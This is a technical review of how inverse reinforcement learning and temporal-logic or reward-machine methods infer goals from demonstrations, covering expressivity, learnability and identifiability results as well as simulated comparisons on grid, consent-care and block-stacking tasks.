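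The theorem on risk compares the discounted totals G₁ and G₂ that two reward functions assign to a trajectory, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If G₁ and G₂ rank all trajectories in the same order, then G₁ = b·G₂ + a for every trajectory, where a and b are constants and b is positive. Someone who is averse to risk might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit adds less. The theorem implies that no other Markovian reward can reproduce the transformed total. However, the theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note that the transformation can be possible in an environment shaped like a tree, where paths never rejoin.

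Their last theorem is about modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. One example is "always be able to return to the start", which a robot can obey without ever going back. For any such task and any one transition function, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the task does. But no single ordinary reward does this for every transition function, unless the task's dependence on the transition function makes no difference to the ranking. The designer would therefore have to work out a new reward for each environment, for example by listing all the states from which the robot can return to the start.

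Switching to logic does not generally solve these problems. Skalse and Abate point out that LTL cannot express modal tasks either, because it describes only what happens along a trace. Computation tree logic, which describes branching futures, can express many of them. Adding memory is enough in principle to express attitudes to risk if the memory includes the reward earned so far, because the robot can then receive the transformed total as its reward at the end of an episode.

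Neither a reward with memory nor a temporal logic formula can express the objective "maximise whichever average reward is lowest". Suppose policy A earns an average of 1 on one goal and 0 on the other, and policy B does the reverse. The lowest average is 0 for each policy. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them earns an average of 0.5 on each goal, so it ranks above both under this objective. But expected reward, with or without memory, and the probability of satisfying a formula are both averages over traces. Under either measure, the coin-tossing robot's score is the average of A's and B's scores, which cannot be higher than both.

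### Tasks that no formula can express

A more obvious limit of a formula is that it can only be true or false of a trace. In an environment without randomness, a policy that makes no random choices produces one trace, so a formula sorts all such policies into at most two groups. Suppose three routes reach yellow in three, five and nine moves. "Eventually recharge" is true of all three. "Recharge within five moves" excludes the longest route but leaves the other two tied. A discounted reward of 1 for reaching yellow ranks all three, with values of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43 if γ is 0.9. Formulas have the same difficulty with trade-offs. If a demonstrator would walk three extra tiles to avoid a puddle but not four, a formula can forbid particular combinations of distance and puddles, but it cannot rank all the remaining ones.

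*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways to specify a goal. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. LTL and reward machines can each express tasks that the other cannot, even though the paper allows formulas to refer to every individual transition. Discounting is part of the reason. With γ = 0.9, a penalty for touching lava after 100 steps shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, whereas the LTL formula for "never touch lava" treats early and late contact alike. Some of the 17 can express everything that LTL and reward machines can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

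Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proposed "win the race" as a substitute for "run as fast as possible". If the runner's risk of losing is h per step, a route of k steps succeeds with probability (1 − h)ᵏ. This has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − h, so the runner hurries because of the risk in its environment. On an empty track, where there is no such risk, walking to the finish satisfies the formula as well as sprinting does.

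The substitute can also favour the slower route. Suppose a ten-step route has a 1 per cent risk at each step and a five-step route has a 5 per cent risk at each step. The chances of winning are then about 90 and 77 per cent, so the longer route is better for a runner that wants to win but worse for one that wants to be fast. The example therefore supports the weaker claim that some goals that seem to be matters of degree are really yes-or-no goals in a risky setting. If a learner could return only formulas, it would at best infer a deadline from watching sprinters on the empty track. It would probably choose the tightest deadline they met, because its likelihood favours strict formulas.

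A reward machine with discounting avoids this trade-off. On the product MDP for the corridor, faster routes to yellow have a higher discounted return, and the reward machine gives no reward for recharging while wet.

### Learning to satisfy a formula in an unknown environment

A robot that has the right formula may still not know the transition probabilities in a new place, and must then learn by trial and error how to satisfy the formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an algorithm can guarantee a result that is probably approximately correct (PAC). For any ε and δ, the algorithm must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every environment, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with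 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

"On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives" proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. PAC-learnable means that an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples that can be bounded without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a trace satisfies it. "No lava for the next ten steps" is finitary, but "never touch lava" and "eventually recharge" are not.

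The difficulty arises even with a single decision. Suppose the robot has two possible moves. One takes it to yellow with probability p and the other takes it to lava with probability p. Otherwise the robot stays where it is. With the right move it will eventually recharge, and with the wrong one it never will. Until it has seen one of the moves take effect, it can only guess which is which. The chance of seeing this within N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to zero if p is small enough. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

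N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 tries if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot does not know p, no fixed number of tries is enough for a guarantee. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on a problem of this kind, and the algorithms needed more samples as p fell.

Discounted rewards avoid the problem because distant success adds almost nothing to the value. If reaching yellow gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9 and p is 0.001, the right move has a value of about 0.01. A robot that chooses the wrong move is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible value, even though it will end up in the lava. The guarantee is easier to give because it restricts what eventually happens less. Rewards averaged over an infinite future also lack such a guarantee without further assumptions, so the difficulty is not specific to logic.

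The theorem also does not count against inferring formulas from demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities, and they fix the trace length, which makes every specification finitary. The theorem matters when a robot is given a formula with no time limit in an environment whose transition probabilities it does not know.

Yang and colleagues describe several ways to get a weaker or more limited guarantee. The designer can set a time limit, change the meaning of the temporal operators, or accept an algorithm that reports how close to optimal its policy is, even if the report is sometimes uninformative. A full guarantee is possible if the designer knows the smallest transition probability in the environment, because p can then no longer be arbitrarily small. A later paper, *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives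 in MDPs* (2023), presents an algorithm for LTL and for a broader class of goals defined by automata on infinite sequences. The earlier theorem still holds, so any such algorithm for non-finitary formulas must use some further property of the environment or relax one of the original requirements.

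## Mathematical results on ambiguity and wrong assumptions

A learner can return the wrong goal for three reasons. The true goal may be missing from its hypothesis class. The demonstrations may fit several goals in the class, so the learner has to choose among them on other grounds. Or the learner may make a false assumption about the demonstrator, such as how far ahead she plans. Logical structure reduces the number of goals that fit, mainly by restricting which goals the learner can return, but it gives little protection against false assumptions.

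### When the true goal is missing

If the hypothesis class does not contain the true goal, one might hope that the best candidate will fit badly and alert the designer. In IRL this need not happen. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a demonstrator who maximises her discounted reward plus β times the entropy of her choices. Her policy is then

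π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Q(s, a) and V(s) are again the values of the action and the state, and a larger β makes her choices more random.

Cao and colleagues fix the environment, the discount factor and any policy that gives every action some chance. They then let v(s) be an arbitrary number for each state, and prove that exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal with v as its value function:

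f(s, a) = β ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

For every such policy, there is therefore some reward that fits it, whatever the demonstrator wanted. In the corridor, the wet robot has to go west from the plain tile first and east from it after drying off, so apart from slips it goes each way half the time. A memoryless learner can reproduce these frequencies exactly with a reward that makes the two directions equally good. But a robot following the fitted policy goes east on its first visit half the time, so it recharges while wet in half its runs.

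Methods that learn automata can detect this error. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) compares what the demonstrator does in the same cell after different sequences of labels. If her action probabilities differ, the two sequences must lead to different memory states. In the corridor, she goes west from the plain tile if she has just come from blue and east if she has visited brown since blue, so the machine must have at least two memory states. The check requires no formula, but it works only if the propositions include the relevant colours. A designer could run it before using ordinary IRL.

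An unrestricted class of formulas can also fit almost anything, because a long enough formula can describe the recorded traces one by one. Fahim and colleagues look for the smallest formula that separates desired traces from undesired ones while misclassifying no more than a chosen fraction of them. They note that a larger formula might misclassify none but would be harder to understand. When the formula's size is limited, a poor fit shows up as misclassified traces.

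### How many rewards fit the same behaviour

The arbitrary numbers v(s) also measure how ambiguous IRL is when its reward class contains the true reward. A grid with 64 cells and four moves has 256 rewards, one for each move from each cell. The move probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per cell, or 192 in total. This leaves 64 numbers undetermined, one v(s) for each cell, even if the learner knows the policy perfectly.

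Setting every v(s) to zero leaves f(s, a) = β ln π(a | s), which rewards the robot for doing whatever the demonstrator did. If she went north from some cell 90 per cent of the time and β is 1, the reward for going north there is −0.1, while the reward for an action she chose 10 per cent of the time is −2.3. A robot that maximises this reward plus the same entropy bonus reproduces her action probabilities in every environment with the same cells and actions, wherever the actions lead. If someone builds a wall across her usual route, she will go round it, but the robot will keep trying to walk through it.

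The earlier kind of ambiguity, in which the discounted value of the next state is added to the reward and the value of the current state is subtracted, is harmless in any environment if the robot calculates these terms from the state it actually reaches. The formula for f(s, a) instead averages over next states using the old transition probabilities, and that average stays in the reward when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules change when policy does.

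*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions over a finite horizon. It also identifies another source of ambiguity, which is that rewards can take any value in situations the optimal policy never reaches. For example, demonstrations on one side of a locked door don't constrain the rewards on the other side, unless the designer assumes that tiles of the same colour have the same reward everywhere.

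More varied demonstrations can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the optimal policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, it can recover the reward up to a constant. The constant remains because adding the same amount to every reward does not affect the policy. Each environment gives its own version of the formula for f(s, a), with its own unknown v. On the 64-cell grid, equating the two versions gives 256 equations in 128 unknowns. If the environments are too alike, many of the equations are redundant. Observing how the demonstrator behaves with the wall in place would rule out the reward that copies her.

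Another remedy is to restrict the class of rewards. Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which the learner can identify a reward that depends only on the state. On the grid, such a reward has 64 values instead of 256, and it generally cannot match the log of the policy.

### How many reward machines fit

Shehab and colleagues study the same question for reward machines. Their learner sees the cells and labels but not the rewards or the machine's memory state, called a node. At most, it can learn a prefix tree policy, which gives the demonstrator's action probabilities in each cell after each possible sequence of labels. Two machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same prefix tree policy, in which case no number of demonstrations in that environment can distinguish them.

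The method collects every pair of label sequences that must lead to different nodes of the machine. A logic solver looks for a machine that separates every pair, starting with one node and adding one at a time until it succeeds. Ordinary IRL on the product MDP then supplies the rewards.

Shehab and colleagues prove that the learned machine is policy-equivalent to the true one if the learner knows the prefix tree policy for all label sequences up to length |S|u², where |S| is the number of cells and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. When the two machines run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of a cell and a node from each machine. Any longer sequence must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats gives a shorter sequence that ends in the same combination. So if the two machines ever lead to different behaviour, they do so on some sequence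 within the bound.

In one test, a robot patrols four rooms in order on a 16-cell grid. The machine has four nodes, so the bound is 16 × 4² = 256, but sequences of up to six labels were enough. The solver found six machines, all of them the true machine with its three non-initial nodes renamed. With a hallway added between the rooms, the robot needed longer sequences to reach every node. Shehab and colleagues used sequences of up to nine labels and again recovered the true machine up to renaming.

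The method had difficulty when the task included something to avoid. A robot had to arrange three blocks in one configuration and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through the forbidden configuration earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. With sequences of up to eight labels and a limit of four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted. With a limit of three, only one did, up to renaming, although the true machine had four.

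The theoretical bound for this task is 960 labels, so longer sequences might have eliminated some of the candidates, but they cannot remove all of the ambiguity. Once the robot has succeeded or failed, nothing it does affects its reward, so it acts at random in either case. The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. A machine with a single final node could therefore give a reward of 10 for arriving by success and 0.2 for arriving by failure, and the robot would behave in the same way. This machine is a valid reward function, but someone reading the diagram could tell success from failure only by checking the rewards on the arrows.

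Shehab and colleagues extend the method to finite sets of demonstrations in the journal version of the paper. Sampling errors in an estimated policy can make two sequences appear to require different nodes when they don't, so the solver can discard some of these pairs. The table gives the number of machines that fit simulated demonstrations of two block-stacking tasks, counting each machine twice because two of its nodes can swap names.

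| Demonstrations | Stack in order | Stack in order and avoid a configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 40 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 4 | – |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

From a million demonstrations, the learner identified the machine for the first task but could not decide between two machines for the second. One was correct, but the other stayed in the same node when the forbidden configuration was made partway through the task, so it kept no memory of the violation. Shehab and colleagues point out that certain sequences would distinguish the two, but that the demonstrator seldom produces them because it acts at random after a violation. This is a serious gap for safety rules, because a careful demonstrator gives the learner little evidence about what should follow a violation.

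A reward machine does reduce the ambiguity in the rewards. The product MDP for the patrol task has 16 × 4 = 64 states, so an unrestricted state reward would have 64 free numbers. In a reward machine, the reward depends only on the current node and the next label. A designer can still assign an arbitrary number h to each of the four nodes, then add γh for the next node to the reward and subtract h for the current one. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any grid with the same labels, because it uses the node that the robot reaches. In general, tying rewards to labels also rules out a reward for copying the demonstrator's actions. This doesn't require an automaton, since a memoryless reward that depends only on tile colour can't express that reward either.

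### How many formulas fit

Perfect knowledge of behaviour would determine much more about a formula than about a reward. Under the trace likelihood with p greater than q, traces that satisfy the formula are more probable than under random behaviour, and all others are less probable. Someone who knew the probability of every trace could therefore sort the traces into successes and failures. Only formulas that classify every possible trace the same way would be impossible to tell apart, such as versions of the task with and without the drying rule on a grid that has no water.

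No learner has this much data. In practice, the learner relies on a score that depends only on p and q, so two formulas with the same p and q get the same score even if they accept very different traces. The bias towards strict formulas can also lead the learner to a rule the demonstrators never had in mind.

Suppose five demonstrators avoid lava on purpose and also happen to miss the water. A robot moving at random satisfies "never red" 40 per cent of the time and "never red or blue" 20 per cent of the time. All five recordings satisfy both formulas, so the scores are

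never red: 5 ln(1/0.4) ≈ 4.6

never red or blue: 5 ln(1/0.2) ≈ 8.0

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues would give both formulas the same prior probability. With that prior, the stricter, wrong formula is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable as the right one.

The calculation is correct given the model. Half of the random traces that avoid red also avoid blue, so if the five demonstrators cared only about lava and otherwise moved at random, the probability that all of them would miss the water is 1 in 32. If they did miss it by chance, more recordings will correct the error, but not immediately. If a sixth demonstrator avoids lava but walks through water, the stricter formula is still about 7 per cent more probable than "never red". If a seventh does the same, "never red" becomes about eight times as probable as the stricter formula.

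But demonstrators don't otherwise move at random. If the water is out of their way, they will keep missing it, and each new recording will double the odds in favour of the wrong formula, reaching about a million to one after twenty. Adding "reach yellow" to both formulas may not solve the problem, because under the model, successful robots still wander.

Given the same recordings, IRL instead learns a penalty for each feature. Suppose the two features are whether a trace touches red and whether it touches blue. The demonstrators never touch either, so maximum-entropy IRL can match their count of zero only by making both penalties infinite. A designer would normally prevent this with a prior that favours small penalties. If each penalty has a standard normal prior, and a random robot's contacts with red and blue are independent, the most probable penalties are about 1.4 for red and 1.2 for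 blue.

A finite penalty on water is a milder error than a ban. If the only route to a recharge tile worth 5 crosses water, the IRL robot takes it. Under the stricter formula, no trace that reaches the tile is allowed. But the penalty on lava is finite too, so the same robot would cross lava for a gain of more than 1.4. The recordings contain almost as much evidence against water as against lava, and IRL cannot correct one error without further information about the other.

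A prior over formulas can reverse the result of the example. Each recording that satisfies both formulas adds one bit of evidence for the stricter one. Suppose each symbol in a formula lowers its prior probability by three bits, a factor of eight, and "or blue" adds two symbols. "Never red" then starts out 64 times as probable as the stricter formula. It is twice as probable after five recordings and half as probable after seven. The size term in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* has this kind of effect.

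A preference for short formulas can also favor an incomplete task, because "avoid lava and recharge" is shorter than the complete task with the drying rule. The method of Fahim and colleagues uses undesired traces to avoid choosing a formula that is too loose. With successful recordings alone, the smallest consistent formula could be one that every possible trace satisfies. A designer who knows that lava destroys robots and water doesn't could put that in the prior, but the distinction would then come from the designer and not from the demonstrations.

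### False assumptions about the demonstrator

Some false assumptions do little damage. If an IRL learner assumes twice the true value of β, the formula for f(s, a) gives rewards twice as large, apart from the usual ambiguity in v, and the best policy stays the same.

A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose a demonstrator chooses equally often between a recharge tile one move away and another five moves away, with no other choices along either route. If her discount factor is 0.9, the farther tile must be worth 1/0.9⁴ ≈ 1.5 times as much to her. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 will infer that it is worth 1/0.5⁴ = 16 times as much. A robot that plans with the learned rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 would go to the farther tile even if it were twenty moves away, although the demonstrator would choose the nearer one.

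Specification inference with fixed-length traces has no discount factor, but the choice of trace length can matter as much. Suppose that at each step a robot acting at random has a 5 per cent chance of reaching yellow and a 5 per cent chance of touching red. The table shows how often it satisfies two formulas.

| Trace length | Eventually yellow | Never red |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 40% | 60% |
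| 50 steps | 92% | 8% |

Given five recordings that satisfy both formulas, "eventually yellow" is about 7 times as probable as "never red" if the traces have ten steps. If they have fifty steps, "never red" is about 250,000 times as probable as "eventually yellow". If the recordings end when the robot recharges and a designer extends them to a common length, the length the designer chooses also determines which formula scores higher.

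Both methods also rely on the assumption that the demonstrator is trying to succeed. Someone who maximises a reward f behaves exactly like someone who minimises −f, and someone trying to satisfy a formula behaves exactly like someone trying to violate its negation. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore have to assume that demonstrators do at least as well as random behaviour. This is reasonable, but a learner cannot test it from the demonstrations. A demonstrator's false beliefs can mislead a formula learner as well. If she wrongly thinks water will damage the robot, a learner that assumes she knows the environment will infer a rule against water.

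The randomness in a demonstrator's choices also has more than one interpretation. IRL researchers often treat it as noise or error. In dynamic discrete choice, a related field of economics, the decision maker always takes the best action but knows things that the observer does not. Rawat and Rust show that, with a suitable distribution for these hidden factors, the two interpretations give the same choice probabilities. Suppose one run in ten crosses water. The demonstrator may have slipped, or may have noticed that the battery was low. A robot should learn something different in each case, but a formula learner that tests "never blue" counts the run as a failure either way.

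Fahim and colleagues attribute discrepancies to the sensors and assume a known limit on how many true-or-false readings in each trace are wrong. A 15-step trace with four colours has 60 readings, so a limit of one error allows 61 possible versions of the trace and a limit of two allows 1,831. The learner may reject the true formula because of a faulty reading if the limit is too low, or dismiss real behaviour as an error if it is too high. In the second case, the learner can still accept "never blue" after a demonstrator deliberately crosses one water tile, because it can treat the blue reading as an error.

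Real demonstrators may not fit any of these models well. Shehab and colleagues tested their method on 200 recordings, each 22 steps long, of mice with restricted access to water in a maze with 127 locations. The entropy model gives every action a nonzero probability, but about 92 per cent of the estimated action probabilities were zero, so they raised the minimum to 0.05 before fitting the rewards. With a limit of two nodes, the method returned a single, easily read machine in which a mouse first looks for water and then explores or goes home, which agrees with what other researchers had observed. But the fitted rewards explain little of what the mice did. The policy they predict was at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's policy, compared with 2.97 for choosing actions uniformly at random. One of the three-node machines did slightly worse than the two-node machine, at 2.71.

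## Simulated comparisons of the two approaches

Several simulations seem to favour temporal logic over IRL, but in most of them the two methods started with different information. In the most direct comparison, IRL lacked the reward features it needed. In another, where logic reportedly needed far fewer demonstrations, people wrote the formulas by hand.

### IRL on a consent norm

Kasenberg and colleagues defend norm inference, their name for inferring a formula from behaviour, as the safer choice when the learner may not know whether a demonstrator is following a norm or maximising a reward. They assume that IRL works when the demonstrator maximises a Markovian reward, and they rely on earlier work to show that norm inference works when the demonstrator follows a norm. Their two experiments test IRL on norm-followers and norm inference on reward-maximisers. Their argument holds if IRL fails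 in the first case and norm inference copes in the second.

The first experiment uses their care robot. At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot should give care exactly when the last signal was consent. The state records the current signal, if there is one, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, which makes six states. In LTL, the norm is

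G((consent ⇒ ((X care) U withdrawn)) ∧ (withdrawn ⇒ ((¬X care) U consent)))

After a consent signal, the robot must give care at every step until the patient withdraws consent. After a withdrawal, it must give none until the patient consents again.

Kasenberg and colleagues ran 500 trials, in each of which a planner that knew the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. They fitted a reward to these demonstrations, with one feature for each of the six states, then let the resulting agent act for another 30 runs of 30 steps. In every trial, the agent chose the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of steps. They say they focus on Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000, and they ran the standard IRL implementation in BURLAP, a reinforcement learning library.

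They blame the lack of memory, since the state records a signal only while the patient is giving it. This explanation is incomplete, because a robot that has obeyed the norm so far can infer the last signal from its own last action. If it gave care at the previous step and there is no new signal, the patient's consent still stands. The rule "obey a signal if there is one, and otherwise repeat the last action" therefore needs only the six states, and it follows the norm perfectly after the first signal, which arrives at the fifth step on average.

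IRL could not learn this rule because of its features. Let R(c, σ) be the reward for a state in which c records whether the robot has just given care and σ is the current signal. The robot's action a determines c in the next state but has no effect on the next signal, so the expected next reward is

0.1 · R(a, consent) + 0.1 · R(a, withdrawn) + 0.8 · R(a, none)

This is the same whatever state the robot is in now, and the action does not affect any later reward. One action is therefore best in all six states, unless the two are equally good. Whatever weights IRL finds, the best plan is to always give care or to never give it, and either plan is wrong about half the time. Over 900 steps, chance variation in the signals would spread the error rates of 500 trials from roughly 35 to 65 per cent, close to the reported range. A newer IRL algorithm with the same six features would have had the same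 problem.

The learned reward could not even make the robot respond to a signal while the patient was giving it, which takes no memory. A robot that obeyed visible signals and guessed at other times would have been wrong in only 40 per cent of steps. With twelve features, one for each combination of state and action, a reward of 1 for each correct choice would have made this behaviour optimal.

The corridor proof is still valid, and a small change to the task would make it relevant here. If the robot's attempts to give care were sometimes unsuccessful, the robot could no longer infer the last signal from the state and would need extra memory. But in the task Kasenberg and colleagues simulated, the features alone were enough to cause the failure.

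The researchers did not run norm inference on the same recordings, so the experiment gives no evidence that a formula learner would have beaten IRL on this task. They say that norm inference could find the norm in principle, but that the search would take a long time because the norm is complex. Its formula has 15 symbols, counting each operator and each occurrence of a proposition. The same kind of search took about nine hours in the vacuum-cleaning world.

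### Norm inference on reward-driven agents

In the second experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues drew a reward for each cell of a 4-by-4 grid from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. In each of 50 trials, a demonstrator followed the optimal policy for 30 runs of 30 steps. Norm inference used one proposition for each cell and returned the formulas with the best trade-offs between fit and length. A planner then acted on each formula.

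In many cases the planner earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues support this with a scatter plot but give no average. The plot includes every formula on the trade-off curve, so a designer would still have to choose one. The experiment did not include IRL, so it does not show how IRL's reward would compare with that of norm inference.

The result is plausible because the best behaviour on such a grid is often simple. A robot with 30 steps should go to the best cell, or to a group of good cells, and stay there as much as it can. For example, a robot that starts on another cell cannot satisfy the formula "always be on cell (1, 1)". But the violation cost counts the steps it spends on other cells, so to minimise this cost it will go straight to (1, 1) and try to stay.

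Such a formula leaves out the other 15 rewards, and total reward is a poor way to detect the omission. Suppose the best cell is worth 1.8, and one of two equally short routes to it passes through a cell worth −2. The demonstrator takes the other route, but a robot following the formula has no reason to prefer either, so it sometimes crosses the bad cell. Crossing it lowers the robot's total reward by about 2 out of roughly 40, so its point on the scatter plot stays close to the demonstrator's. If the bad cell is lava, crossing it is the most important mistake, even though it changes the total reward so little.

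Kasenberg and colleagues compare norm inference to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. This can work even when it has none. The comparison fits their experiment, in which the formulas helped reproduce behaviour although no demonstrator was following a norm. But the planner acted on the same grid as the demonstrators, so it could do well even with a formula that misstated the demonstrator's goal.

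### Formulas that people wrote in advance

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) claim in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* that their method outperforms maximum causal entropy IRL. However, users supply the STL formulas, and the method uses the demonstrations only to assign rewards to states, not to infer or revise the formulas.

The user first divides the requirements into hard and soft ones and specifies which depend on which. In the grid experiments, avoiding obstacles is a hard requirement. Reaching the goal is a soft requirement that depends on avoiding obstacles, and reaching the goal quickly depends on both. The weight of each requirement's formula is the total number of formulas minus the number it depends on, so the weights are 3, 2 and 1. A softmax function, which exponentiates the weights and rescales them to add up to 1, converts these to about 0.67,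 0.24 and 0.09.

Each demonstration's score is the weighted sum of the margins by which it satisfies the formulas. If a demonstration meets every requirement, the states along its path get positive rewards. If it breaks a hard requirement, only the states that violate it get a penalty. The method adds up these rewards, weighting demonstrations with better scores more heavily.

The robot then learns a policy by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The formulas also help during training, because the robot's reward includes its margin on the hard requirements and an episode ends as soon as the robot violates one.

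Puranic and colleagues report the following numbers of demonstrations and average times to infer the rewards. FrozenLake is a grid game with holes to avoid, on a 4-by-4 or 8-by-8 map. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a flag on a hill.

| Task | Demonstrations, IRL | Demonstrations, STL method | Seconds, IRL | Seconds, STL method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 70 | 3 | 3.77 | 2.62 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 150 | 5 | 6.81 | 2.74 |
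| FrozenLake, 4-by-4 | 150 | 4 | 3.96 | 2.81 |
| FrozenLake, 8-by-8 | 800 | 5 | 13.18 | 3.11 |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 | over 60 | 2.95 |

They also say that their method recovered a more accurate reward on the 5-by-5 grid. The true reward there was 2 at the goal, 0 at two cells to avoid and 1 everywhere else. The formulas refer to the robot's distance from the goal and from the nearest obstacle, so the user had already given the method both locations. A shortest-path search set the time limit for reaching the goal quickly. Someone with these formulas could have ranked the goal above ordinary cells and ordinary cells above obstacles without watching any demonstrations.

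IRL had to infer the same ranking from routes alone. All its demonstrations were optimal, whereas the STL method also received bad or suboptimal ones, along with formulas that identified what was wrong with them. The STL method's smaller number of demonstrations therefore supports the claim that a user who can write down the main requirements may need to demonstrate much less. It is not evidence that inferring a formula is easier than inferring a reward. A better test of the method would give IRL the two distances as features, or give the STL planner no demonstrations and measure how much worse it performs.

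Puranic and colleagues also report that IRL could not recover a reward for visiting two goals, while their method found a short, safe route to both. IRL had no record of which goal the robot had already visited, though one extra bit per goal would have provided it. The STL method avoids this problem by learning how to travel each leg, joining the legs in every order, and keeping the route that best satisfies the soft requirements. The number of orders grows quickly, from two for two goals to 120 for five.

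### Automata combined with IRL

Other researchers infer an automaton and then use IRL to learn rewards on the product MDP. Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn the automaton with L*, an algorithm that builds one from answers to yes-or-no questions. They ask the demonstrator whether a particular sequence of subgoals completes the task, and the demonstrator answers by trying it in the environment.

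On the coloured grid, the learner might ask about three sequences and find that "yellow" succeeds, "blue, yellow" fails and "blue, brown, yellow" succeeds. A robot that has touched nothing and one that has just touched blue must then be in different memory states, because going to yellow next succeeds only for the first. A robot that has touched blue and then brown can share a state with one that has touched nothing, unless a later answer shows that they differ.

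When a sequence succeeds, the demonstrator records several more runs that follow it. A neural network learns a reward from these runs, taking the robot's state, the automaton's state and the action as input. If the resulting policy completes the task too rarely, the learner looks for a sequence that the automaton misclassifies and starts another round of questions.

Memarian and colleagues used navigation tasks to compare their method with IRL without memory and IRL with added memory bits. The differences were largest on tasks with a complicated structure, such as a long sequence of subgoals with repetitions, where their method was at least nine times as likely as the baselines to complete the task. The baselines must therefore have succeeded at most about 11 per cent of the time on these tasks.

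The second baseline, IRL with memory bits, makes the comparison more informative than one with memoryless IRL alone. Suppose each bit records whether the robot has visited one of the subgoals, and the task is "yellow, brown, yellow, blue". The bits for yellow and brown are both on after the second visit, and the third visit doesn't change them, so the robot cannot tell whether to go to yellow or blue next. An automaton can have a separate state for each stage. Its advantage comes from having suitable memory. A designer who knew that the task was a fixed sequence could have given IRL a counter instead, but learning the automaton doesn't require anyone to know this in advance.

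The questions also provide a lot of information, and can reveal what happens after a violation, which careful demonstrators seldom show. But someone has to try the forbidden sequence, which on a real robot could mean recharging it while it is wet. The environment must also signal whether each attempt succeeded. People often use IRL because they have no such signal, and a learner that has one could use it for ordinary reinforcement learning.

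Wang and Atanasov (2021), in *WFA-IRL*, use recorded demonstrations instead of questions. Each one comes with a numerical score, and the learner knows what score counts as success. They fit a weighted finite automaton, whose memory is a list of m numbers. Each label multiplies the list by a matrix, and the predicted score of a sequence is

α₀ᵀ W₁ W₂ … W_T β

where α₀ is the starting list, Wₜ is the matrix for the label at step t, and β converts the final list into a score. Two numbers are enough for the drying rule. The list (1, 0) can stand for "dry", (0, 1) for "wet" and (0, 0) for "failed". With β = (1, 1), the score is 1 unless the robot has recharged while wet.

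The method finds the size of the memory from a table whose rows are beginnings of sequences and whose columns are endings. Each entry is the score of the two joined together. For the drying rule, part of the table would be:

| Beginning | Followed by yellow | Followed by brown, yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, brown | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, yellow | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a weighted sum of the first two, so the table has rank 2 and the automaton needs two numbers. Learning the drying rule requires failed demonstrations. If all the recorded scores were 1, a table of rank 1 would fit them, and the corresponding automaton could accept every sequence, including those that break the rule.

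Once they have the automaton, Wang and Atanasov learn a cost for each state and action from the successful demonstrations. They adjust the costs until a planner working on the product of the automaton and the environment chooses actions with probabilities similar to the expert's. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one task, the robot has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They report that their automata correctly separate accepted from rejected sequences and that the learned behaviour carries over to new settings.

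Neither method produces a fully interpretable goal. Memarian and colleagues produce a readable automaton, but a neural network computes the rewards within each stage. A weighted automaton's memory can also be hard to interpret. Its two numbers need not correspond to "dry" and "wet", because a change of coordinates can mix them without changing any score.

### How well learners recover a known formula

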